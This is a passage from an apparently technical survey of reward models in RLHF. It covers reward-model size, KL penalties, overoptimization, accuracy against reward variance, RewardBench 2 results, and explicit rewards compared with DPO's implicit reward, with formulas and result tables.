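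Zhu and colleagues also increased the number of training problems to 44,000 by adding synthetic ones without test cases. The 8B policy's score rose by 1.0 point with CodeScaler, fell by 0.8 with AceCodeRM and rose by 1.6 with SkyworkRM, though the SkyworkRM figure is the best result before training collapsed. Adding prompts thus had a much smaller effect than the choice of reward model, in line with Ivison and colleagues' low ranking of prompts.

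### Stronger policies, longer training and the KL penalty

A larger policy usually gains less from the same reward model. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one started with a higher gold score and improved less. In Hou and colleagues' experiment with the 32B reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. A strong policy already avoids the mistakes that a modest reward model can detect, so it has less to learn.

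Hou and colleagues saw the gains shrink with a 200B reward model too, so enlarging the reward model along with the policy doesn't fully solve the problem. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the better way to divide parameters between the policy and the judge depended on the type of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8B policy and a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy and an 8B judge, by 1645 to 1513. With thinking judges, the 4B policy and 8B judge did better, by 1488 to 1402.

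It is less clear whether stronger policies overoptimize sooner. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with a 4B thinking judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130, the 4B policy at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end, at about step 460. These results may not conflict, because a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, however, the larger policy's KL divergence grew more slowly.

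The length of training matters because the advantage of a better reward model may appear only late. When Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy with a 4B thinking judge, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. Hou and colleagues found a milder version of this divergence when they trained with more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

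Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes might delay the peak. Under Gao and colleagues' PPO formula, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Adding a KL penalty limits overoptimization and takes fewer resources than training a better reward model, but it doesn't improve the reward model. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in PPO, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to other training settings.

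Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty was useful mainly with a weak reward model. Training against their 7B reward model tended to collapse early, and they recommend the penalty in such cases. With the penalty in place, they also averaged the loss over each answer before averaging over the batch, and limited extreme rewards. These two changes extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps. The Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, but the last 400 steps brought no improvement in substance. The policy was still training against a reward model that favoured style, and over those 400 steps the ordinary score rose by 2.1 points while the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and the AIME 2025 score by 2.0.

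These measures weren't necessary with the 72B reward model. Wang and colleagues trained their 8B model against that reward model with and without the measures. The version without them scored 91.0 on Arena-Hard and 75.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 90.0 and 73.8 for the version with them. This test used a different policy from the one with the 7B reward model, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

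Raychev and colleagues also got better results with weaker regularization. When they trained policies with an answer-only judge, the peak gold rating was 357 at the highest value of DPO's coefficient $\beta$ they tried (0.1) and 1122 at the lowest (0.002). The strongest penalties seem to have kept the policy too close to its starting point to learn much from the judge.

Ivison and colleagues' lower KL penalty for the 70B reward models makes the effect of size harder to isolate, but given these results, keeping the penalty the same would have put the larger models at a disadvantage. A better reward model helps most when the policy moves far from the SFT model, and a penalty tuned for a weaker reward model prevents that. The best test would tune the penalty and training length separately for each reward model and compare the peaks, as Gao and colleagues' curves allow. None of the benchmark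 experiments fully does this, so they probably understate how much a larger reward model can help.

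## Theory and synthetic tests of reward-model accuracy

In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, a reward model that scored nearly 19 points higher on RewardBench did not measurably improve the policy. This could be because reward models matter little, or because accuracy, which RewardBench measures, only weakly predicts how well a reward model trains a policy.

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Every pair counts equally, but training moves a policy towards the answers with the highest scores. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible answers, and a reward model orders them correctly except that it puts the worst one first. It ranks 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrongly, so it is 98% accurate, yet a policy that maximizes its reward learns to write the worst answer. A reward model that puts the best answer first and reverses the order of the rest is only 2% accurate,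 but maximizing its reward leads to the best answer. Real reward models are less extreme, so researchers have run experiments to test how well accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality.

### Synthetic tests

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then optimized the same starting model against each reward model, using either best-of-N or PPO. Each reward model took a turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gives 90 pairings. They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's answer pairs. For the policy, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

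$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were trained on the proxy and on the gold model. If the starting, proxy-trained and gold-trained policies score 1, 2 and 3, training on the proxy achieves half the gain of training on the gold model.

The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounts for about 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh, but they also found that proxies with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

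They found that measuring accuracy on answers from the model being trained didn't consistently improve the prediction, and that using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation under PPO only from 0.64 to 0.67. The choice of which answers to compare mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs set a top-ranked answer against a middling one, and for best-of-N, a middling answer against a poor one. They suggest this is because PPO optimizes harder, so the policy soon writes mostly good answers and the reward model has to tell good answers from better ones.

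They also worked out what accuracy should predict if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Let $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviation of the true reward and $\sigma_z$ that of the noise. On average, a fraction $s = \sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2)$ of any rise in the score is then a real improvement. Wen and colleagues solved the relation between $s$ and the accuracy $a$ numerically, but it also has a closed form:

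$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the rise in proxy reward is real, compared with half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy. If errors were random, accuracy would be a sufficient measure, but proxies with similar accuracy overoptimized to different degrees. With one gold model, the gold reward barely fell as best-of-N optimization continued, and with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Some errors must therefore be systematic, which lets optimization exploit them.

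The setup probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is in practice. The proxies and gold models share an architecture and most of their training data, and they differ mainly because of random label noise. Human labels contain shared biases, such as a preference for long answers, and a reward model can learn these without losing accuracy on human-labelled tests. The 90 pairings also come from only ten PPO runs, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent runs.

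Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, older language models with fewer than a billion parameters, as policies for writing long answers to ambiguous factual questions. The dataset had 3,853 training examples. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, stopping after different numbers of steps to obtain a range of accuracies. They then trained the policies with PPO and scored the results with three independent reward models.

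| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the most accurate models. The evidence is weak. The judges are wrong in 22 to 30% of cases, which makes them barely more accurate than the best reward models they are meant to assess. The search for the best policy also covered many reward models and many stages of PPO training. Only one reward model per task can be the most accurate, so a lucky result is more likely to come from one of the others. Accuracy also varied with the length of reward-model training, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

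Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, small policies and a single reward-model architecture. Their results show that the most accurate reward model isn't always the best choice, but they don't establish an ideal level of accuracy for modern models. The reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality.

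### How widely rewards must vary

There is a theoretical reason why the spread of rewards should matter. Suppose a policy can give only two answers, a good one with probability $p$ and a bad one with probability $1-p$. A single parameter, the logit $\theta$, sets the probability through $p = \sigma(\theta)$. If the rewards are $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected reward and its gradient are

$$J = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

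When the two answers are equally likely, the gradient is 0.25 times the reward gap. A reward model with a gap of 0.01 gives a gradient of 0.0025, and one with a gap of 1 gives 0.25. Both models rank the answers correctly, but under plain gradient ascent the policy takes 100 times as long to improve with the smaller gap.

A KL penalty also changes the policy that training converges to. With a coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the good answer by $e^{0.01/0.05} = 1.22$ for the small gap, which raises its probability only from 50% to 55%. For the large gap the factor is $e^{20}$, so the policy almost always gives the good answer.

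Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend this argument to language models. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the answers that the policy itself would write to a prompt. In the two-answer example it is $p(1-p)(r_A-r_B)^2$. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to

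$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. In the two-answer example the variances differ by a factor of 10,000, so the bound differs by a factor of about 22, while the actual time differs by 100.

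The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The bound also depends on the length of the answers and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. If that sensitivity grew enough during training, it could make up for low variance. Under the theorem, low variance makes learning slow, but high variance doesn't guarantee that the policy learns anything good.

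Razin and colleagues prove two further theorems for a simplified "tabular" policy, in which every possible answer has its own adjustable logit, so training on one answer doesn't generalize to similar ones. They show that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve this policy, while an almost completely inaccurate one improves it quickly. The inaccurate model resembles the earlier one with 2% accuracy, which gets the best answer right and little else. They stress that at almost any level of accuracy some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the result doesn't mean that accurate reward models are bad.

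They also prove that the starting policy can determine which of two reward models is better. In the two-answer example, if the policy gives the good answer only 0.1% of the time, a reward gap of 1 produces a gradient of about 0.001, less than half the gradient that a gap of 0.01 produces when the answers are equally likely. A reward model can therefore be useful for one policy and nearly useless for another that rarely writes the answers the model rewards.

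Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results.

### What normalization repairs

Developers often normalize rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. In the two-answer example, when both answers are equally likely, the standard deviation is half the gap, so both reward models have a gap of 2 after normalization and train the policy identically. Adam, the optimizer that Razin and colleagues used, also makes the overall scale matter less, because it divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Scores that are uniformly too small are therefore not a serious problem in practice.

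Normalization can't correct an uneven spread of rewards across prompts. Razin and colleagues sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and normalized the 5,000 rewards by their overall mean and standard deviation. This makes the total variance 1, so their measure of reward variance is the share of the total that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts, for example because a reward model scores all answers to easy questions highly. The policy can't learn from this variance because it doesn't choose the prompts.

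One test of the theory used a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance, made by multiplying the ground-truth reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. Dividing all rewards by one standard deviation leaves the reward gaps between answers to those prompts 1,000 times too small compared with the rest. Normalizing each prompt separately would restore them. But with an ordinary reward model, it would also magnify differences between answers that are about equally good, and those differences may be mostly error.

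Multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't help either, because it enlarges the useful gradient and the sampling noise by the same factor. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards didn't change the pattern of results. They suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between answers, but how best to do this is still an open question.

### Experiments on reward variance

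In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground-truth reward. They relabelled UltraFeedback with it and trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs written by the policy. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against each reward model using RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

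| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All pairs from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunk ground-truth model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, one trained reward model raised the true reward faster than the ground truth did. Overoptimization can change the ordering in longer training. Accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

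After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because one of the models compared was designed to be accurate and slow. Each correlation is based on at most seven reward models. Results were less clear in four variations of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy. The table shows correlations with the gain in true reward. The last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both the policy's and UltraFeedback's answers.

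| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B policy | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| 1B policy | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 1B policy, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 1B policy, different ground-truth reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 1B policy, different normalization | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance alone is a modest predictor in four of the five experiments. With a different normalization, which divides by the average spread within prompts, accuracy predicts better than variance. The combined measure predicts best in every row, though only narrowly in the third. A useful reward model therefore seems to need both accuracy and variance.

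Tests with public reward models support this. Razin and colleagues trained six policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters against four reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring reward model had the highest variance for all six policies. Policies trained against it gained the most on the reward they were trained on, but never the most in true reward. The highest-scoring reward model was best for four of the six policies, though for one of these its lead was within the variation between runs. RewardBench scores were therefore a reasonable but not reliable guide to which reward model would work best here.

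### Whether newer benchmarks predict better

RewardBench became less useful as reward models improved. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top reward models' scores on it correlated negatively with the performance of the policies trained on them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, maths and precise instructions. In most areas the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

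The new benchmark predicts best-of-N results well. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the average result of choosing among 16 answers. Malik and colleagues also trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. For comparison, the SFT model scored 54.1, and a DPO model trained on the Tülu preference data scored 60.3. The table groups the reward models by their starting model and training prompts.

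| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | PPO policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-based, including Tülu prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu-based, deliberately or otherwise poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu-based, other prompts only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct-based | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

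RewardBench 2 identifies very poor reward models but doesn't distinguish between the reasonably good ones. Among the nine in the top row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points and policy scores by only 1.2, and the two are slightly negatively correlated (about −0.25). The three Llama-based reward models have the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but PPO training with them barely improved on the SFT model.

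Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same line of models as the policy. The gap remained when they lowered the KL penalty. They also found that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. This preference could pull a policy towards an unfamiliar style, but they didn't show that it causes the gap. RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and the benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly.

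Other recent proposals change what the benchmark measures. *R-Align* (2026) reports that a generative reward model's accuracy only weakly predicts the results of RLHF, while a score for the reward model's reasoning correlated with them at 0.947 on HelpSteer3. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *Personalized RewardBench* to test whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. They report that it predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier benchmarks when the policies are judged on the same kind of personal criteria. Neither result shows that a general benchmark can predict a policy's performance after PPO.

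### Attributing gains to the reward model

A mismatch between model families can't explain why Ivison and colleagues saw only small gains from more accurate reward models, because their reward models and policy all started from Tülu 2. In light of these results, the small gains look more like the top row of the table from Malik and colleagues, where every reasonably good reward model led to about the same policy score. DPO reached almost the same score without a reward model, so something other than reward-model accuracy may set the limit, such as the preference data or the size of the policy.

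The reward model can matter even when policy performance doesn't rise with its accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the policy's average ranged from 38.0 to 60.7 when only the reward model changed. Without the deliberately poor reward models, the range was still 6.2 points, about the size of DPO's gain over the SFT model. Most of that variation came from whether the reward model matched the policy and its prompts, which accuracy doesn't measure.

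The same problem affects the comparison between DPO and PPO. With the best matching reward model, PPO finished 0.4 points ahead of DPO, partly because Malik and colleagues chose the best checkpoint from each PPO run. With the Llama-based reward models, PPO finished 3.9 to 5.8 points behind. A researcher who picked the reward model with the highest benchmark score would conclude that DPO is the better algorithm.

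## Explicit reward models compared with the reward implied by DPO

DPO avoids the risk of a reward model that doesn't suit the policy, but its implicit reward can also be inaccurate. Researchers can test the accuracy of implicit and explicit rewards in the same way. These tests show how the way each method represents the reward, one of the four practical differences between DPO and PPO, could contribute to the gap between them.

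### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models (instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and on the same preference data (Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback). They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets: the two training datasets it had not seen, Nectar, answers to questions from Reddit (WebGPT) and summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over three runs. The unfamiliar-data columns average the five other datasets.

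| Starting model | Training dataset | Familiar data, explicit | Familiar data, implicit | Unfamiliar data, explicit | Unfamiliar data, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Chatbot Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 7B | Chatbot Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
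| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Chatbot Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On familiar data the two kinds of reward model are about equally accurate. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, and the column averages differ by only 0.1 points. On unfamiliar data the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments and in all nine rows of the table. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit model was on average 3% less accurate, and at most 7% less accurate.

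On datasets they weren't trained on, the explicit models lose 10.4 points on average and the implicit ones lose 13.2, so most of the loss doesn't depend on how the model represents the reward. These datasets also have different judges, and even a model that perfectly predicts one judge's preferences will get some of another's pairs wrong.

The size of the implicit model's deficit is uncertain. It averages 3.7 points for Gemma 2B, 1.4 for Gemma 7B and 3.2 for Mistral 7B. Lin and colleagues also list Gemma 2B's scores on each test dataset, and the explicit model leads in 11 of those 15 cases. The figure of over 90% probably counts each run's average over the five datasets. The separate scores give an average lead of 2.1 points, not the 3.7 in the table, which suggests that they come from a different set of runs.

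Two smaller tests with Gemma 2B changed the prompts and the answers separately. In one, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with the same people labelling both. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B Instruct, and a version of Llama 3 8B with further preference training, write new answers for GPT-4 to label. The implicit model was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. The second test is closer to preference training, where the policy's own answers differ from those in the dataset.

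### Labelling new pairs with each reward

A reward model that is less accurate on unfamiliar answers should produce worse labels for them. Lin and colleagues tested this with iterative DPO. They first trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback. In each later round, the current policy wrote eight answers to every prompt in a new set, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. The reward model was either an explicit one trained on UltraFeedback or the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. The table gives the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

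| Source of labels | Before training | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

The two extra rounds added 3.8 points with explicit labels and 1.0 with implicit ones. Because the loss, the prompts and the number of answers were the same, the 2.7-point difference must come from the labels. But Lin and colleagues ran the test on one 2-billion-parameter model and one benchmark. Each win rate has a sampling error of a little over one point, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

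The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why the implicit labels added so little. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy after the first DPO round, so that its implicit reward is $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_0/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The best policy under this reward, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y\mid x)$$

which is the policy that training has already reached. Any further gain has to come from departing from this ideal case. For example, if the second round uses $\pi_0$ as its reference, the optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_0^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which repeats the first round's changes. An answer whose odds doubled in the first round doubles them again. Picking the best and worst of eight answers also exaggerates small differences in reward, because DPO treats every chosen answer simply as better. An explicit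 reward model can rank answers differently from $\pi_0$, even though it learned from the same pairs, so its labels can correct the policy.

Repeating the first round's changes can still be useful. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the implicit reward to build the pairs for later rounds of DPO, without outside feedback. This raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by more than 8% for every base model they tried. The result doesn't show whether explicit labels would have done better, but it does show that the 1.0-point gain for Gemma 2B isn't a general limit.

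### How training on one pair changes other scores

Lin and colleagues measured the implicit model's deficit but did not establish its cause. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the deficit to the words in the answers. Their argument starts from how the two kinds of model calculate a score.

A language model converts the text it has read so far into a list of numbers called the hidden representation, written $h$. To predict the next token, it multiplies $h$ by a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. An explicit reward model replaces the matrix with a single row $u$, which it applies once, after reading the prompt and the whole answer:

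$$r(x,y) = \langle u,\, h_{x,y}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The implicit reward instead adds up one term for every token of the answer, where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

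Razin and colleagues calculate how one training step on a pair $(x, y_w, y_l)$ changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only the row $u$ or the matrix. For the explicit model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g = \sigma(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w))$ is a positive weight that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. The score of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is more aligned with the better answer's than with the worse one's. The words in $\bar y$ affect its score only through this representation. Since language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, what the model learns about "yes" should carry over to "certainly".

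For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\,\beta^2\,\big[A(y_w) - A(y_l)\big], \qquad A(v) = \sum_{k}\sum_{j}\rho_{kj}(v)\,\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\; h_{x,v_{<j}}\rangle$$

This expression again compares representations, but it does so for every pair of token positions and multiplies each comparison by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

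$$\rho_{kj}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_j] - \pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<j}) - \pi_\theta(v_j\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{t}\pi_\theta(t\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(t\mid x,v_{<j})$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. When they are the same, the coefficient is positive, and the implicit reward behaves like the explicit one. When they differ, the coefficient can be negative, and it tends to be when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as with synonyms. Raising the score of one wording can therefore lower the score of another with the same meaning.

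Suppose, for example, that the policy can answer a question with "yes" (probability 40%), "sure" (40%) or "no" (20%), and is trained to prefer "yes" to "no". A training step raises the logit of "yes" by a small amount, which we call one unit, and lowers the logit of "no" by the same amount. The log-probability of each token changes by its logit change minus the probability-weighted average logit change, which is $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ units.

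| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 40% | +1 | +0.8 |
| "sure" | 40% | 0 | −0.2 |
| "no" | 20% | −1 | −1.2 |

The reward DPO implies for "sure" falls, even though "sure" means the same as "yes". An explicit reward model would raise the reward for "sure" if it represents the two answers similarly.

### What the theorem proves

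Razin and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about generalization to new words. It assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, that every training answer is one token long, that both kinds of model can fit the training data perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. The test answers are also single tokens, and none of them appear in the training answers. Under these conditions, both models learn to rank every training pair correctly, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% throughout training, however good the representations are.

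This happens because, with one-token answers, each training step changes only the logits of the two tokens in the pair. Two tokens that never appear in training keep their original logits, so their implicit rewards remain equal to each other. The accuracy measure counts this tie as half correct.

The explicit model's row $u$ converges in direction to the separator that ranks all the training pairs correctly with the widest possible margin:

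$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \langle u,\, h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\rangle \ge 1 \;\text{ for every training pair}$$

After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. If the starting language model's representations place "certainly" near "yes" and "nope" near "no", the explicit model will rank the new words correctly. Otherwise, the theorem does not guarantee it.

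Real answers are much longer than one token, and most of their words appear somewhere in the training data. Real training also changes the hidden representations, which adds terms that the formulas leave out. The theorem therefore identifies a possible cause but can't establish the size of its effect. Razin and colleagues estimated that size by training whole networks on longer answers.

### Paraphrases and Hamiltonian cycles

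Their simplest test used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts to prefer agreement, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

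| Prompts | Answers | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Original | 1 | 1 |
| Test | Original | 1 | 1 |
| Training | Paraphrased | 1 | 0.022 |
| Test | Paraphrased | 1 | 0.019 |

The explicit models ranked every paraphrase correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below the 50% that the theorem predicts for new words. Part of the reason may be the choice of paraphrases. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", but the only training answers that begin with "My" are two of the four disagreeing ones. An implicit model that has learned to lower the probability of "My" as a first word would penalize both agreeing paraphrases. Razin and colleagues describe this kind of superficial cue, but because of it, the 2% figure probably overstates how badly implicit models handle paraphrases in general.

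A second test concerned the conjecture, which Lin and colleagues cite, that implicit reward models do worse because writing a good answer is harder than recognizing one. If an implicit reward model had to learn to write correct answers in order to recognize them, it would struggle on tasks where writing them is the harder part. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to. For any task, there is a policy $\pi$ whose implicit reward scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, and for which

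$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x) \;\le\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

The implicit reward measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, so an answer can have a high reward and still be very unlikely. Suppose the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward margin of 1 between correct and incorrect answers, the trained policy could rank answers perfectly while writing a correct one only about once in 45,000 attempts. A margin of 0.1 is also enough for perfect ranking, but the policy would then write correct answers at most 2.7 times as often as the reference model.

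Razin and colleagues tested whether an implicit reward model can rank answers well without being able to write good ones. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that follow the links of a network, visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard for large networks. They trained Pythia 1B models on 1,000 networks of ten points, each paired with a valid and an invalid route. On 200 new networks, the explicit model ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 99.3%. When asked to write a route for each network in the training and test sets, the implicit model produced no valid ones. So difficulty writing good answers can't be the general explanation for why implicit models rank answers less accurately.

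### Changes of wording and changes of subject

The largest test used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from each one, using either 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from the RewardMATH dataset. They repeated every run three times and tested the models on several sets of 200 pairs.

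The test sets separate two kinds of distribution shift. A token-level shift changes the wording but keeps the meaning, while a domain shift changes the subject. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the token-level test used answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and the domain test used maths and code instead of chat. Razin and colleagues read 40 of the paraphrases and judged that 39 kept the original meaning. For the models trained on RewardMATH, the token-level test used the maths questions in RewardBench, and the domain test used chat and code.

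The table gives accuracy in percent. It also gives the reward margin, which is the average difference between the two scores in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in the test set.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
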